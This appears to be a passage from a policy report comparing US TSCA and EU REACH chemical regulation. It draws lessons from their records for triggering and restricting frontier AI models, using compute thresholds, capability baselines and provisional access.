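No release solves 15 more exercises than the last, so a regulator that compares each version with its predecessor never restricts anything. If the regulator instead compares each version with the best public model on 1 January, it restricts the second version, before most of the improvement has reached the public. This baseline works even if nobody is trying to evade the rule, for example if five rival companies each take one of the steps.

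The baseline date has to move eventually, or every new model would trigger the controls. If the regulator resets it each January, a developer can still avoid the trigger by taking one step a year, but the same five steps would then take more than three years. That delay would at least give everyone else time to react. Anderljung and colleagues listed avoiding large jumps between model generations among the stricter safety standards that frontier models may need. Small steps help only if people have enough time between them to notice what each one changes.

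Under EU law, a provider cannot obtain separate classifications by splitting the output of one large training run into several releases. The European Commission treats everything the provider develops from that run as the same model, with one classification and one continuing duty to assess risks. The rule does not combine separate training runs, so five runs would still produce five models.

### Too many models, or too few

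Critics argue that compute triggers will soon cover models that pose no severe risk. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Each developer would pay for audits, reports and risk plans, and regulators would have less attention for the few models that need it.

The EU addresses this by letting providers rebut the presumption and letting the Commission change the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026. Maldonado wants the US Congress to order a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regular updates would be enough, because training compute may become a steadily worse guide to what models can do.

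A better reply is to use the triggers in sequence. Training compute or company spending could determine who has to test, and a measured comparison with the public baseline could determine which capabilities to restrict. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute as an initial filter of this kind, to be refined later. At the earlier figures of $10 million to test a model and $200 million to restrict it for three months, restricting 200 models would cost $40 billion. Testing all 200 and restricting only the ten found to have a new capability would cost $4 billion, including $1.9 billion to test the other 190.

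The opposite complaint is that compute thresholds miss efficient models. Developers can get high capability without a large training run through distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one). Further training can also add skills with little compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

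Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this problem is less serious than it appears for the leading models, which are likely to exceed any threshold that lawmakers set today. A spending trigger would also cover a large company's small models. But neither trigger would cover a capable model from a small company. The Commission could designate such a model once its abilities became known, but if the company had published the weights, people would already have copies.

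## What does the record of the US chemicals law show?

The United States has regulated new chemicals under both defaults. For forty years, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let a company make a new chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intervened. Since 2016, the company has had to wait for EPA to reach a decision. Because the agency and the industry stayed the same, comparing the two periods is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, though many other things also changed.

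### How the 1976 law worked

TSCA treated old and new chemicals differently. About 62,000 substances were already in commerce when EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979. They went onto a list called the TSCA inventory and could stay on the market without review. They still made up about three quarters of the inventory 28 years later, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

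Anyone who wanted to make a chemical that was not on the inventory had to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before starting. The notice gave the chemical's identity, its intended uses, the expected production and the number of workers who might come into contact with it. The company also had to submit any health and environmental data it already had or could reasonably obtain, but it did not have to run any tests. If EPA did not act within the 90 days, production could begin, and the chemical then joined the inventory.

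EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data, and that only about 15% contained health or safety data, such as whether the substance irritated the skin. To fill the gap, EPA used models that compared the new molecule with similar ones that had already been tested. The accuracy of these estimates was limited by how closely the molecules resembled each other. In 2005, 26 years after the reviews began, GAO recommended that EPA develop a strategy for improving and validating the models.

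### Evidence of risk before evidence of risk

EPA could make companies test an existing chemical, but it normally had to issue a formal rule first. To do so, it had to show that the available data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require testing, even when it knew almost nothing about the chemical.

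Under the law, EPA could avoid this circular problem by showing instead that companies made the chemical in substantial quantities and that people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. But this also required a rule, and officials told GAO that finishing one could take two to ten years. By 2007, EPA had issued rules requiring tests on about 200 existing chemicals and had negotiated tests on about 60 more, which together make up less than half of one percent of the 62,000.

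Restricting an old chemical was harder still. EPA had to find that it presented or would present an unreasonable risk, weigh the economic effects, and choose the least burdensome effective remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all products containing asbestos, whose health effects are among the best documented of any substance, and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court sent parts of the ban back to the agency, partly because EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. From 1976 to GAO's report in 2007, EPA used this power on only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, and it added none after the court's ruling.

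EPA therefore asked companies for data through a voluntary programme on 23 chemicals to which children are often exposed. Companies agreed to sponsor 20 of them. By 2007 EPA had decided that five of these needed further data. The sponsor of one agreed to provide it. The sponsor of two others had stopped making them and declined, and the sponsor of the remaining two was still undecided.

EPA could restrict new chemicals more easily. It could act if there was too little information to evaluate a chemical and the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. The head of the programme told GAO that this was easier to show than that a chemical "will" present such a risk. The 1976 law therefore already contained part of a strict default, but EPA had to invoke it case by case before the 90 days ended.

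By 2007, EPA's reviews had led to some action on about 3,800 of the 33,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, or 12%. In more than 1,700 cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after hearing that EPA planned controls. In more than 1,300, EPA ordered workplace controls, tests once production reached a certain level, or both. These figures don't show how many of the other 88% were harmless and how many only looked harmless because nobody had tested them.

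### A decision on every chemical

Since the 2016 Lautenberg amendments, a new chemical is no longer approved simply because EPA has not objected. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that EPA must now make a formal finding on each new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. If EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may go ahead. EPA must issue an order if it finds that the chemical presents or may present such a risk, if it has too little information, or if companies will make the chemical in large quantities and exposure may be substantial. The order is usually a consent order, which the company signs and which may require gloves or tests, cap production, or prohibit consumer use.

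Under TSCA, a lack of evidence now leads to controls, as it would under default high-risk treatment. But TSCA is stricter during the review, because nobody may sell the chemical. Its trigger is also much broader, because any molecule not on the inventory counts as new, even if it closely resembles one that companies have sold for decades.

Congress did not add a minimum set of tests. EPA officials told GAO that a company still has to supply only what it knows or can reasonably find out. EPA can therefore now rule against a company for lack of evidence without having told it how much would be enough. Twelve of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed wanted EPA to clarify its requirements, and one suggested that the agency publish the minimum tests a company was likely to need.

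The chemist Richard Engler worked at EPA for 17 years and now advises chemical companies. Engler (2025), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, gave Congress the yearly figures behind this table of EPA's decisions on premanufacture notices:

| Year | Decisions | Decisions without restrictions | Cases withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 324 | 12% | 25% |
| 2018 | 206 | 12% | 23% |
| 2019 | 293 | 19% | 12% |
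| 2020 | 235 | 10% | 14% |
| 2021 | 87 | 32% | 36% |
| 2022 | 96 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 101 | 10% | 24% |
| 2024 | 135 | 8% | 13% |

Over the whole period since the 2016 reform, 85% of EPA's decisions on new chemicals came with restrictions. Under the old law, its reviews had led to action of any kind on only 12% of new chemicals. Most of the difference must come from the law and how EPA applied it, because new chemicals did not become that much more dangerous in 2016. The figures don't show under which law EPA judged the risks more accurately. They also count a requirement to wear gloves the same as a ban on consumer use.

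Engler complains that good data rarely help companies avoid restrictions, which is the most serious of Engler's complaints for anyone who hopes that strict defaults produce evidence. By Engler's account, EPA often asks for specific tests, accepts the results and restricts the chemical anyway, unless it rates the hazard as low for both health and the environment. In 2024 only 8% of decisions came without restrictions. If good data did not improve those odds, testing would pay only if avoiding the restrictions were worth more than 12.5 times the cost of the tests. A default that restricts almost everyone gives companies little reason to investigate. However, Engler speaks for an industry that wants fewer restrictions, and 32% of decisions in 2021 came without any, which suggests that EPA was not restricting everything automatically.

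An EPA order can itself give manufacturers an incentive to test a chemical. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) describes consent orders for two chemicals used in making semiconductors. The manufacturers may start production but must stop at a set time limit unless EPA has received certain test results. Two campaign groups, CHIPS Communities United and the Sierra Club, challenged the orders in court in August 2026. Earthjustice, the legal organisation that announced the suit, says EPA identified possible risks of cancer and sudden death, admitted it lacked the information to calculate them, and still allowed immediate use.

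If Earthjustice is right, EPA gave these chemicals a fairly lenient start under a strict law, and workers will bear the risk while the tests are under way. But the companies have a deadline and must stop production if they miss it. An AI regulator could do the same by granting access to a model for a fixed period that ends unless the developer delivers the promised evaluation. That makes sense only if the harm that could occur during the period is tolerable.

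### Ninety days on paper

EPA seldom meets its deadline. GAO found that, of the reviews EPA completed from 2017 through 2022, typically fewer than 10% were finished within the initial 90 days. Citing the same GAO work, Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies, puts the number of reviews at 1,163 and says the share taking 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%.

The delays rarely break the rules, because a company may "voluntarily" suspend the review period. EPA obtained suspensions in almost all the cases that overran. The company cannot make the chemical during a suspension. It could refuse to suspend the review, but EPA would then presumably decide based on the information it already had, and most decisions bring restrictions.

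EPA officials mainly blamed a shortage of staff and expertise. GAO warned in 2023 that without better workforce planning, the agency would probably keep struggling to recruit and retain the people it needed. Old computer systems added to the delays. One manufacturer spent six weeks dealing with technical errors before EPA accepted its notice as complete and the 90 days began. EPA showed signs of improvement at the end of 2024, completing 56 risk assessments in December, up from 32 in November. But it had received 192 notices of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year and decided only 135 premanufacture notices in the calendar year, so it was still working through the queue slowly.

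Delays like these would matter even more for AI. A 181-day review is about twice as long as the 93-day gap between the leading closed and open models in December 2026, so a regulator working at EPA's pace would often decide after people could get the capability elsewhere.

### Exemptions and followers

Companies can avoid a full notice through several exemptions. The low-volume exemption covers chemicals made in small amounts. EPA follows the same general risk assessment steps as for a full notice, but in less time, then grants or denies the request. A company with an exemption can start supplying customers while it files a full notice (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*). Other exemptions cover certain polymers, research, test marketing, and chemicals with low releases and exposures.

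There is little sign that the 2016 reform drove companies towards these exemptions. Exemption requests made up about half of all submissions in 2007. They also made up about half from the reform to November 2024 (2,573 requests and 2,623 notices), and 56% in the 2024 fiscal year. EPA has since narrowed the exemptions. Manufacturing Dive reports that a rule finalized in December 2024 and in force since 17 January 2025 requires advance notice of new PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. In practice, that keeps new PFAS out of the low-volume route.

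The simplest way to avoid review is to use a chemical already on the inventory, which normally requires no notice. This includes chemicals that were new a few years ago, because once the first maker has started production and the chemical has joined the inventory, any other company can make it too.

A consent order binds only the company that signed it. Suppose EPA lets a company make a solvent on condition that its workers wear respirators and nobody sprays it. A second company could still sell the same solvent for spraying. EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule, which declares any use outside the original conditions to be a "significant new use". Anyone who plans such a use must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance and go through a review. A later company that keeps to the original conditions can go ahead without a review. EPA can also issue such a rule for a chemical that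 it considers unlikely to pose a risk in its present uses, if other uses might be dangerous.

EPA used to restrict the first maker of a new chemical quite often without restricting later makers. By 2007 it had issued orders on more than 1,300 new chemicals but significant new use rules on only about 570, so roughly 700 or more orders bound only the first maker. Many of those chemicals may never have reached the market. EPA now generally issues a rule with each order. A default for AI would need similar rules, because conditions that one developer accepts do not bind a rival whose model has the same capability.

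### Did the reform drive new chemistry away?

Engler told Congress that the reform had reduced innovation and was hastening the launch of new chemicals outside the United States. Every company that handles a restricted chemical must keep records showing that it followed the conditions, and a missing record can bring a fine of more than $50,000 a day. Customers, he argued, would therefore rather buy an older chemical that carries no such duties, even if it is more hazardous. This is Huber's double standard again, driven largely by customers' fear of fines.

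Engler's best evidence concerns three substances that were nearly identical to ingredients on Safer Choice, EPA's list of recommended chemicals for products such as detergents. EPA found the new versions too hazardous for consumer products. The two programmes apply different standards. Safer Choice identifies the best ingredients of each kind, whereas a TSCA review determines whether a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, and EPA is not allowed to consider cost. A detergent ingredient can therefore be among the safest available and still harm fish. If the restriction sends customers back to a worse detergent, the Safer Choice comparison is more useful than the TSCA review.

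The number of notices fell sharply after the 2016 reform, but the decline began much earlier. By Engler's figures, EPA received about 600 premanufacture notices a year before 2016, about 400 a year afterwards, and fewer than 200 in each of the three years before the testimony. The 33,000 new chemicals that companies submitted in TSCA's first decades average about 1,200 a year, and GAO's figures for 2007 imply about 750. Notices had therefore already halved before the reform, which may have accelerated the decline.

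Notices are also a poor measure of innovation. According to EPA, about half of the chemicals in the notices it received under the old law never reached the market. If companies have only stopped filing notices for products they were unlikely to make, little has been lost. Showing that chemical innovation is moving abroad would require counting the chemicals sold in Europe or Canada but not in the United States, and comparing that with the same count from before 2016. Engler says there are many such products but gives no count.

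The interviews in GAO's 2025 report offer more direct but limited evidence. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays. Six said the review process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, and four said it harmed innovation. GAO did not check these accounts, and the companies had an obvious interest in quicker reviews. On the other hand, GAO interviewed only companies that had filed a notice, so it could not hear from any that had given up on the American market.

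The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, defends the law in *Draft House Bill Would Gut Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), arguing that the law protects the people most at risk from toxic chemicals and citing a poll in which 82% favoured it. The poll measures support for the law and does not show how many illnesses it has prevented. EDF's case depends on illnesses that did not happen and Engler's on products that nobody sold, and both are hard to count. GAO found that EPA's new chemicals division followed none of the recommended practices for building and using evidence about its own results, so EPA is poorly placed to settle the matter. Of the industry's claims, the delays are well established, a bias towards older chemicals is likely, and a move abroad is unproven.

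### Congress in 2026

Republicans in both chambers of Congress took up the industry's complaints in early 2026. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a broad House draft released in January and a Senate draft released in February that focuses on new chemicals. The House draft would speed up approvals and prioritize chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026) reports that the draft would also make it harder for EPA to ask for more time.

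A change to one definition might matter more than the deadlines. EPA currently has to consider every use of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would limit this to uses foreseen as "more likely than not". If there were a 30% chance that customers would spray a solvent and damage their lungs, EPA would have to leave spraying out of its assessment. Engler has a point that EPA shouldn't treat every conceivable misuse as foreseeable, but a fixed threshold of 50% takes no account of how bad the harm would be.

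Neither draft became law. As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the amendments and extended EPA's authority to charge companies fees for its chemicals work only until 11 December 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but was unlikely to make larger changes. Under the present law, a loss of fee income would keep new chemicals off the market for longer, whether or not they were dangerous, whereas an underfunded EPA under the old law would have let more through unexamined.

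## What does the record of the European chemicals law show?

Europe required tests on new chemicals long before it required them on old ones. From 1981, a company that wanted to sell a new substance had to notify the authorities and supply test results, and by the 1990s these duties began at 10 kilograms a year. About 100,000 substances already on the market went onto a separate list and needed no tests. In a 2001 white paper, the European Commission estimated that these older substances made up more than 99% of the volume of chemicals sold. Public authorities were responsible for assessing them and had selected about 140 for a full assessment.

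The same white paper counted about 2,700 new substances since 1981, or 135 a year. In the United States, where companies did not have to run any tests, they added about 20,000 chemicals to the TSCA inventory between 1979 and 2007, by GAO's count, or roughly 700 a year. The American figure includes many polymers, which European law mostly exempted, so the tests cannot be the only reason for the fivefold gap. But they gave European manufacturers a clear reason to keep using existing substances, because testing a new one could cost tens of thousands of euros.

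### One rule for old and new

The regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, known as REACH, took effect in June 2007 and put old and new substances under the same basic duties. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier of safety data. Larger volumes add further requirements.

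| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, skin irritation, a first test for gene mutations |
| 10 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A 90-day toxicity study, a study of effects on the unborn, long-term tests on water life |
| 1,000 | A fuller study of effects on reproduction and, in some cases, a cancer study |

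The bands apply to each manufacturer or importer separately, as *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step* explains. If twelve importers each bring in 9 tonnes of a solvent, Europe receives 108 tonnes, but each importer must submit only the data for the lowest band. A single importer of the same 108 tonnes would also have to submit the 90-day study.

Companies could keep selling existing substances while they gathered the data. The deadline was the end of November 2010 for the largest volumes and for substances suspected of causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Substances above 100 tonnes followed in mid-2013 and the rest in 2018. The 1976 American law had set no such deadlines and left existing substances alone until the EPA found a reason to act.

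Registration is less strict than the slogan suggests. *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* notes that REACH is not a pre-marketing approval process in the strictest sense. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, and a company registering a new substance can normally start after three weeks if the agency raises no objection. The company therefore has to produce evidence about the substance, but if the authorities later want to restrict an ordinary substance, they have to show that its risks are unacceptable.

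For the most hazardous substances, REACH shifts the burden of persuasion too. The EU can put a substance of very high concern, such as a carcinogen, on an authorisation list with a date after which nobody may use it without permission. An applicant generally has to show that it can adequately control the risk. If it can't, GAO explains, it can get permission only if the social and economic benefits of the use exceed the risks and there is no suitable alternative. This part of REACH is the closest to default high-risk treatment, although substances are listed because of a known hazard, and many have been in use for decades.

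### Sharing the cost of a test

Companies that register the same substance must submit most of their data jointly. If one of them already has a study on vertebrate animals, the others may not repeat it. They must ask for access and pay a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" share of the cost. Three companies that need a €300,000 study might each pay €100,000. A company pays only for data that its own tonnage band requires. If the owner and a newcomer can't agree on a price, ECHA can let the newcomer rely on the study and leave the owner to claim its share in a national court. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary, later registrants can use it without paying.

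These rules reduce the disadvantage of going first. A later company must also register and contribute to the tests, whereas under TSCA it can usually just start production. The later company has less bargaining power than the one that holds the data, and small firms have complained about the price of access to it.

### What Europe learned

By the last deadline in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances in nearly 90,000 registrations. In 2003 the Commission had expected the industry's direct costs for the whole programme to be about €2.3 billion over eleven years. According to a later evaluation for the Commission, meeting the 2010 deadline alone cost roughly €2 billion.

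The law produced what *Global Analysis of Publicly Available Safety Data for 9,801 Substances* describes as the largest collection of chemical toxicity data in history, most of it about substances that had been on sale for years. In its *REACH Evaluation*, even the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups that wants much stricter enforcement, credits the law with "real progress" in understanding chemicals. The huge increase in animal testing that some critics had predicted did not happen, partly because companies registered fewer chemicals than expected, according to *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method (NAM)*.

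Sachs (2009) predicted in *Jumping the Pond* that REACH would reverse TSCA's incentive for companies to remain ignorant of their chemicals' toxicity, because they now needed toxicity data to enter a €537 billion market. REACH did make companies submit far more data than EPA's test rules ever had.

The data collected are still limited for most substances. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* looked at more than 20,000 registered substances and found that only 19% had data on every area of health concern. For 62%, the data covered only short-term exposure, allergic sensitisation and damage to genes. REACH uses tonnage as a rough measure of how much people are exposed to a chemical and requires little data on substances made in small amounts, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone failed to comply.

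### The German reviews

The best evidence on whether companies supplied even the data that the law required comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, whose researchers reviewed thousands of dossiers for the German Environment Agency. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) began with substances made or imported in amounts of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. It looked for eight kinds of information, such as whether the substance damages genes, builds up in animals or harms water life.

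Of the 1,814 dossiers that could be evaluated, 58% fell short on at least one kind of information, usually on only one or two. Two common faults were tests on a material that did not match the registered substance and studies that did not follow the proper guidelines. The other 42% were left undecided because the company had replaced at least one standard test with data on another substance or with a reason for not testing. Only one dossier was found to meet every requirement, though some of the undecided ones may have met them too.

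*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined those replacements in the same dossiers. The results varied greatly with the kind of information. From 19% to 56% of the entries were adequate, and 12% to 61% lacked essential data or needed correction. According to Food Packaging Forum, an average of 31% complied across all eight kinds, 32% did not, and the rest were still undecided.

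Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes and examined a random sample of 500 more closely. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining 31%. Entries on harm to aquatic life failed most often, at 46%, so at least 46% of the dossiers had a failure somewhere. On harm to reproduction, the reviewers could confirm compliance for only 14% of entries and left 76% undecided.

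The 2020 review found that companies seldom used the standard tests. An accepted guideline study of the registered substance itself settled only 12% of the entries, while 57% relied on a substitute or on an argument that no test was needed, both of which REACH permits. The reviewers judged these substitutes mostly by formal rules, such as whether the dossier contained a justification and an acceptable study of the other substance. They did not judge scientific quality, so a substitute could comply and still be wrong about the chemical.

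### Ways to pass without testing

The most common substitute is read-across, which predicts a substance's effects from tests on a similar one. It can be good science, and it spares animals. About three quarters of dossiers submitted for the first two deadlines used it for at least one kind of information, according to *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance*. Of the read-across arguments that Oertel and colleagues checked in the middle band, 61% met the formal criteria and 17% did not. Those that failed lacked an adequate justification or relied on a poor study of the similar substance.

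Read-across, which uses another substance's results in place of a new study, is attractive because it saves money. Suppose a study of effects on reproduction costs €400,000 and a written argument for read-across costs €20,000. If ECHA checks one dossier in five, always spots a weak argument and then only orders the missing study, a weak argument costs the company €100,000 on average (€20,000 plus a fifth of €400,000). To make it cheaper to do the study from the start, the authorities would have to add a penalty of more than €1.5 million for each weak argument they caught. A company can still choose how good its evidence will be when a rule requires evidence, and checks without penalties do little to change that choice.

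A company can also declare its substance an intermediate, a chemical that a factory converts entirely into something else. If the substance stays inside closed equipment throughout, the company can file a much shorter dossier and needs no authorisation. The exemption makes sense when the declaration is true, because few people will be exposed. But ECHA reviews dossiers, and only a national inspector can see whether workers open the equipment to take samples.

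The tonnage bands also give companies a way to avoid testing. A company must provide a 90-day study once it sells 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, so it may keep its sales just below that amount or leave part of the market to a second importer. This is usually legal, and it resembles keeping an AI model just below a compute threshold.

Other dossiers have become outdated. If a company registers 90 tonnes and is selling 300 five years later, it must provide more data, but ECHA may not find out until the company updates its registration. REACH at first required updates "without undue delay", but a 2020 regulation replaced that phrase with fixed deadlines, which are three months for many kinds of change. Late updates were still a problem in 2026, when ECHA's fourth report on the law listed them among the obstacles to evaluating chemicals, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift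 toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

The evidence for these practices is uneven. The German reviewers measured weak read-across directly, but they could not tell whether a company had cut corners or misunderstood complicated rules. The incentive is obvious with intermediates and tonnage bands, but outsiders can't easily see how often companies act on it.

### What enforcement changed

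ECHA's early completeness check was weak because it was largely automatic. It could confirm that a company had filled in a field, but not that the contents made sense. In 2016 the agency added manual checks so that companies could no longer pass by entering an empty justification.

The more serious test is the compliance check, in which ECHA staff examine whether the data meet the legal requirements. REACH originally required ECHA to check 5% of dossiers. In 2019 the EU raised the target to 20%, and ECHA had met it by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra. By the end of 2024 it had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, including 34% of those for substances above 100 tonnes, National Law Review reports. In the example above, checking 20% of dossiers instead of 5% raises the average cost of a weak argument from €40,000 to €100,000, which is still only a quarter of the price of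 the study.

The checks keep finding gaps. In 2018, ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 cases, according to Food Packaging Forum. In 2025, it sent 208 requests after 214 checks, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The higher share doesn't show that dossiers got worse, because ECHA picks those it suspects of having gaps and may have become better at picking them. The replies to its requests are more telling. ECHA evaluated 241 replies in 2025 and found 30% of them insufficient, even though it had formally demanded specific data. It referred those cases to national authorities for enforcement.

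ECHA usually gives a company a year or more to run the tests, and the substance normally stays on the market in the meantime. Benakis (2019), in *Half of checked chemicals unsafe for current use, officials find*, reported that unreliable industry data had stalled safety checks on nearly two in three priority chemicals. A company with a hazardous product can therefore gain from a bad dossier twice, by saving the cost of the test and by postponing any restriction. Default high-risk treatment would remove the second gain, since the controls would stay until there was good evidence.

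### The chromium trioxide case

Authorisation does start with a restriction, but the case of chromium trioxide shows how hard it was to apply. Platers use chromium trioxide to give metal parts a hard, corrosion-resistant surface, but it causes lung cancer. The EU put it on the authorisation list with a cut-off date of 21 September 2017, after which a company could use it only with permission or while an application filed on time was pending.

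REACH lets a supplier apply on behalf of its customers. In 2015 a group of chromium trioxide suppliers did so for plating and surface-treatment firms across Europe, many of them too small to prepare their own applications. To include all these firms, the suppliers described the uses in broad terms such as "functional chrome plating", which applies to products as different as printing rollers and hydraulic cylinders. The application covered hundreds of workplaces with different equipment, but the evidence of how much chromium workers inhaled came from only some of those workplaces.

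ECHA's scientific committees noticed the problem and reported considerable uncertainty about exposure. The Commission nevertheless authorised most of the uses in December 2020, more than three years after the cut-off date. It tried to fill the gaps with conditions that required the companies to measure exposure and supply more specific information later.

The European Parliament challenged the decision, and on 20 April 2023 the EU Court of Justice annulled it for the main plating and surface-treatment uses (case C-144/21). The Court held that the Commission must establish that an applicant meets the legal requirements before granting an authorisation. The Commission may attach conditions, but they cannot make up for missing evidence about the risks or the alternatives. Because an immediate ban would have disrupted many industries, the Court kept the authorisation in force for up to a year.

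The platers kept using a known carcinogen for more than six years after the cut-off date, first under a pending application and then under an authorisation that the Commission should not have granted in that form. Many later applied individually. In 2025 ECHA proposed replacing the authorisation requirement for chromium trioxide and related substances with a general restriction, which would allow certain uses if companies kept exposure and emissions below set limits.

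A single application saves hundreds of small firms from writing nearly identical documents, and an understaffed authority can review it once. But the applicant knew less about the risks than its customers did, and a customer with unusually poor ventilation got the same permission as everyone else. AI developers are in a similar position when they apply on behalf of customers who connect a model to their own tools and data.

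The judgment also limits an idea that looked promising in the American record, letting production start on condition that test results follow. The Commission tried something similar with chromium trioxide, and the Court found that REACH did not permit it. Lawmakers who want an AI regulator to grant provisional access in return for later evidence will have to say so in the statute.

### The revision that stopped in 2026

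The Commission had been planning to overhaul REACH since 2020. Its first full proposal, in September 2025, failed an internal quality review by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026, Jessika Roswall, the European commissioner for the environment, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a full revision. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) quotes her as saying that reopening the law would not help "at a point where we need certainty and predictability".

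The decision appears to rule out changes to the registration and authorisation procedures, so the procedure that failed in the chromium trioxide case remains. It also rules out registration for polymers, which REACH exempts. The Commission can still amend the technical annexes through a committee procedure without the Parliament, and could use this power to require more data on substances made in small volumes. It has also promised better enforcement against non-compliant products at the EU's borders and inside the market. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reported in September that it was still unclear which of the proposed amendments would go ahead. One of these is a safety factor for people's combined exposure to many chemicals, which REACH mostly assesses one at a time.

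The German chemical industry association, VCI, welcomed the decision and said companies needed less bureaucracy. Campaigners blamed lobbying. Food Packaging Forum reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbyists, had counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society groups. Industry had more access, but the count does not show whether the meetings changed the outcome. Britain, which copied REACH after leaving the EU, has had trouble with even the original design. In December 2025 its government confirmed plans to postpone the 2026, 2028 and 2030 deadlines for submitting data to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

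### Did REACH slow innovation?

REACH relaxed the previous law's rules for new chemicals in two ways. It raised the threshold for registering a new substance from 10 kilograms to one tonne, so a company could sell a hundred times as much before it had to submit a dossier. It also lets a company use larger amounts for product and process research for five years without registering the substance, and the company can ask for an extension. The company has to notify ECHA, which may impose conditions, and it can supply the substance only to a list of named customers. This exemption lets a company find out whether a product is worth testing before it pays for the tests.

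Consultants studied the law's effects on innovation in 2012 and 2015 for the Commission, relying heavily on surveys and interviews with companies. They found that firms had moved scientists from research to registration work, and that some had dropped products that no longer justified the cost. But the new data and the threat of authorisation had also led some firms to look for safer substitutes. Small firms felt the costs most, because a dossier costs about the same whether a company earns a lot or a little from the substance. In 2013 the Commission cut registration fees for small and medium-sized firms by between 35% and 95%, though the fee is often small compared with the cost of the data.

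Surveys like these are weak evidence about the law's overall effect. A company can report how many chemists it moved to paperwork but not what they would have invented. Dropped products are also ambiguous evidence, since one of the law's aims is to have hazardous substances withdrawn when good alternatives exist.

### Europe and America compared

REACH and the American law, as amended in 2016, both set requirements that a company must meet before it may sell a new chemical. They differ in what they require and in what happens when the evidence is poor.

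| | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Data for a new substance | What the company has or can reasonably find | A set list that grows with tonnage |
| Usual wait before sale | At least 90 days on paper, often more than 180 | About three weeks once the dossier is ready |
| Official decision on safety | For every new chemical | Only for some substances, usually after sale begins |
| If the data are inadequate | EPA restricts the chemical | ECHA asks for better data while sales continue |

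REACH clearly gives regulators more data than the EPA gets. It specifies in advance which tests companies need and applies the same list to old substances. But the EPA makes a decision on every new chemical, whereas after fifteen years ECHA had checked the quality of fewer than a quarter of its registrations.

The delays in the table are hard to compare directly. In Europe, the three-week wait starts when a company submits a complete dossier, and the tests before that may take a year or more. For an American company that runs no tests, most of the waiting comes after it files. A fair comparison would measure the time from the decision to sell a chemical to its first sale, which neither agency's review figures show.

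The number of new substances is even harder to compare. An American company has to notify EPA of a new chemical at any volume unless an exemption applies, while a European company can make less than a tonne a year without registering. Polymers count only in the United States. The European reform began shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, and American notices were falling long before the United States reformed its own law. A simple count of new chemicals in each market would mostly reflect these differences.

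The two systems also affect each other, as Sachs expected. Many companies sell the same chemical in Europe and the United States, and American law requires them to give EPA the safety data they already have. If a company pays for a 90-day study to satisfy ECHA and later files a notice with EPA, it must include the study. EPA therefore decides some cases with evidence that only the European law required.

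## What happened elsewhere when strict controls were relaxed?

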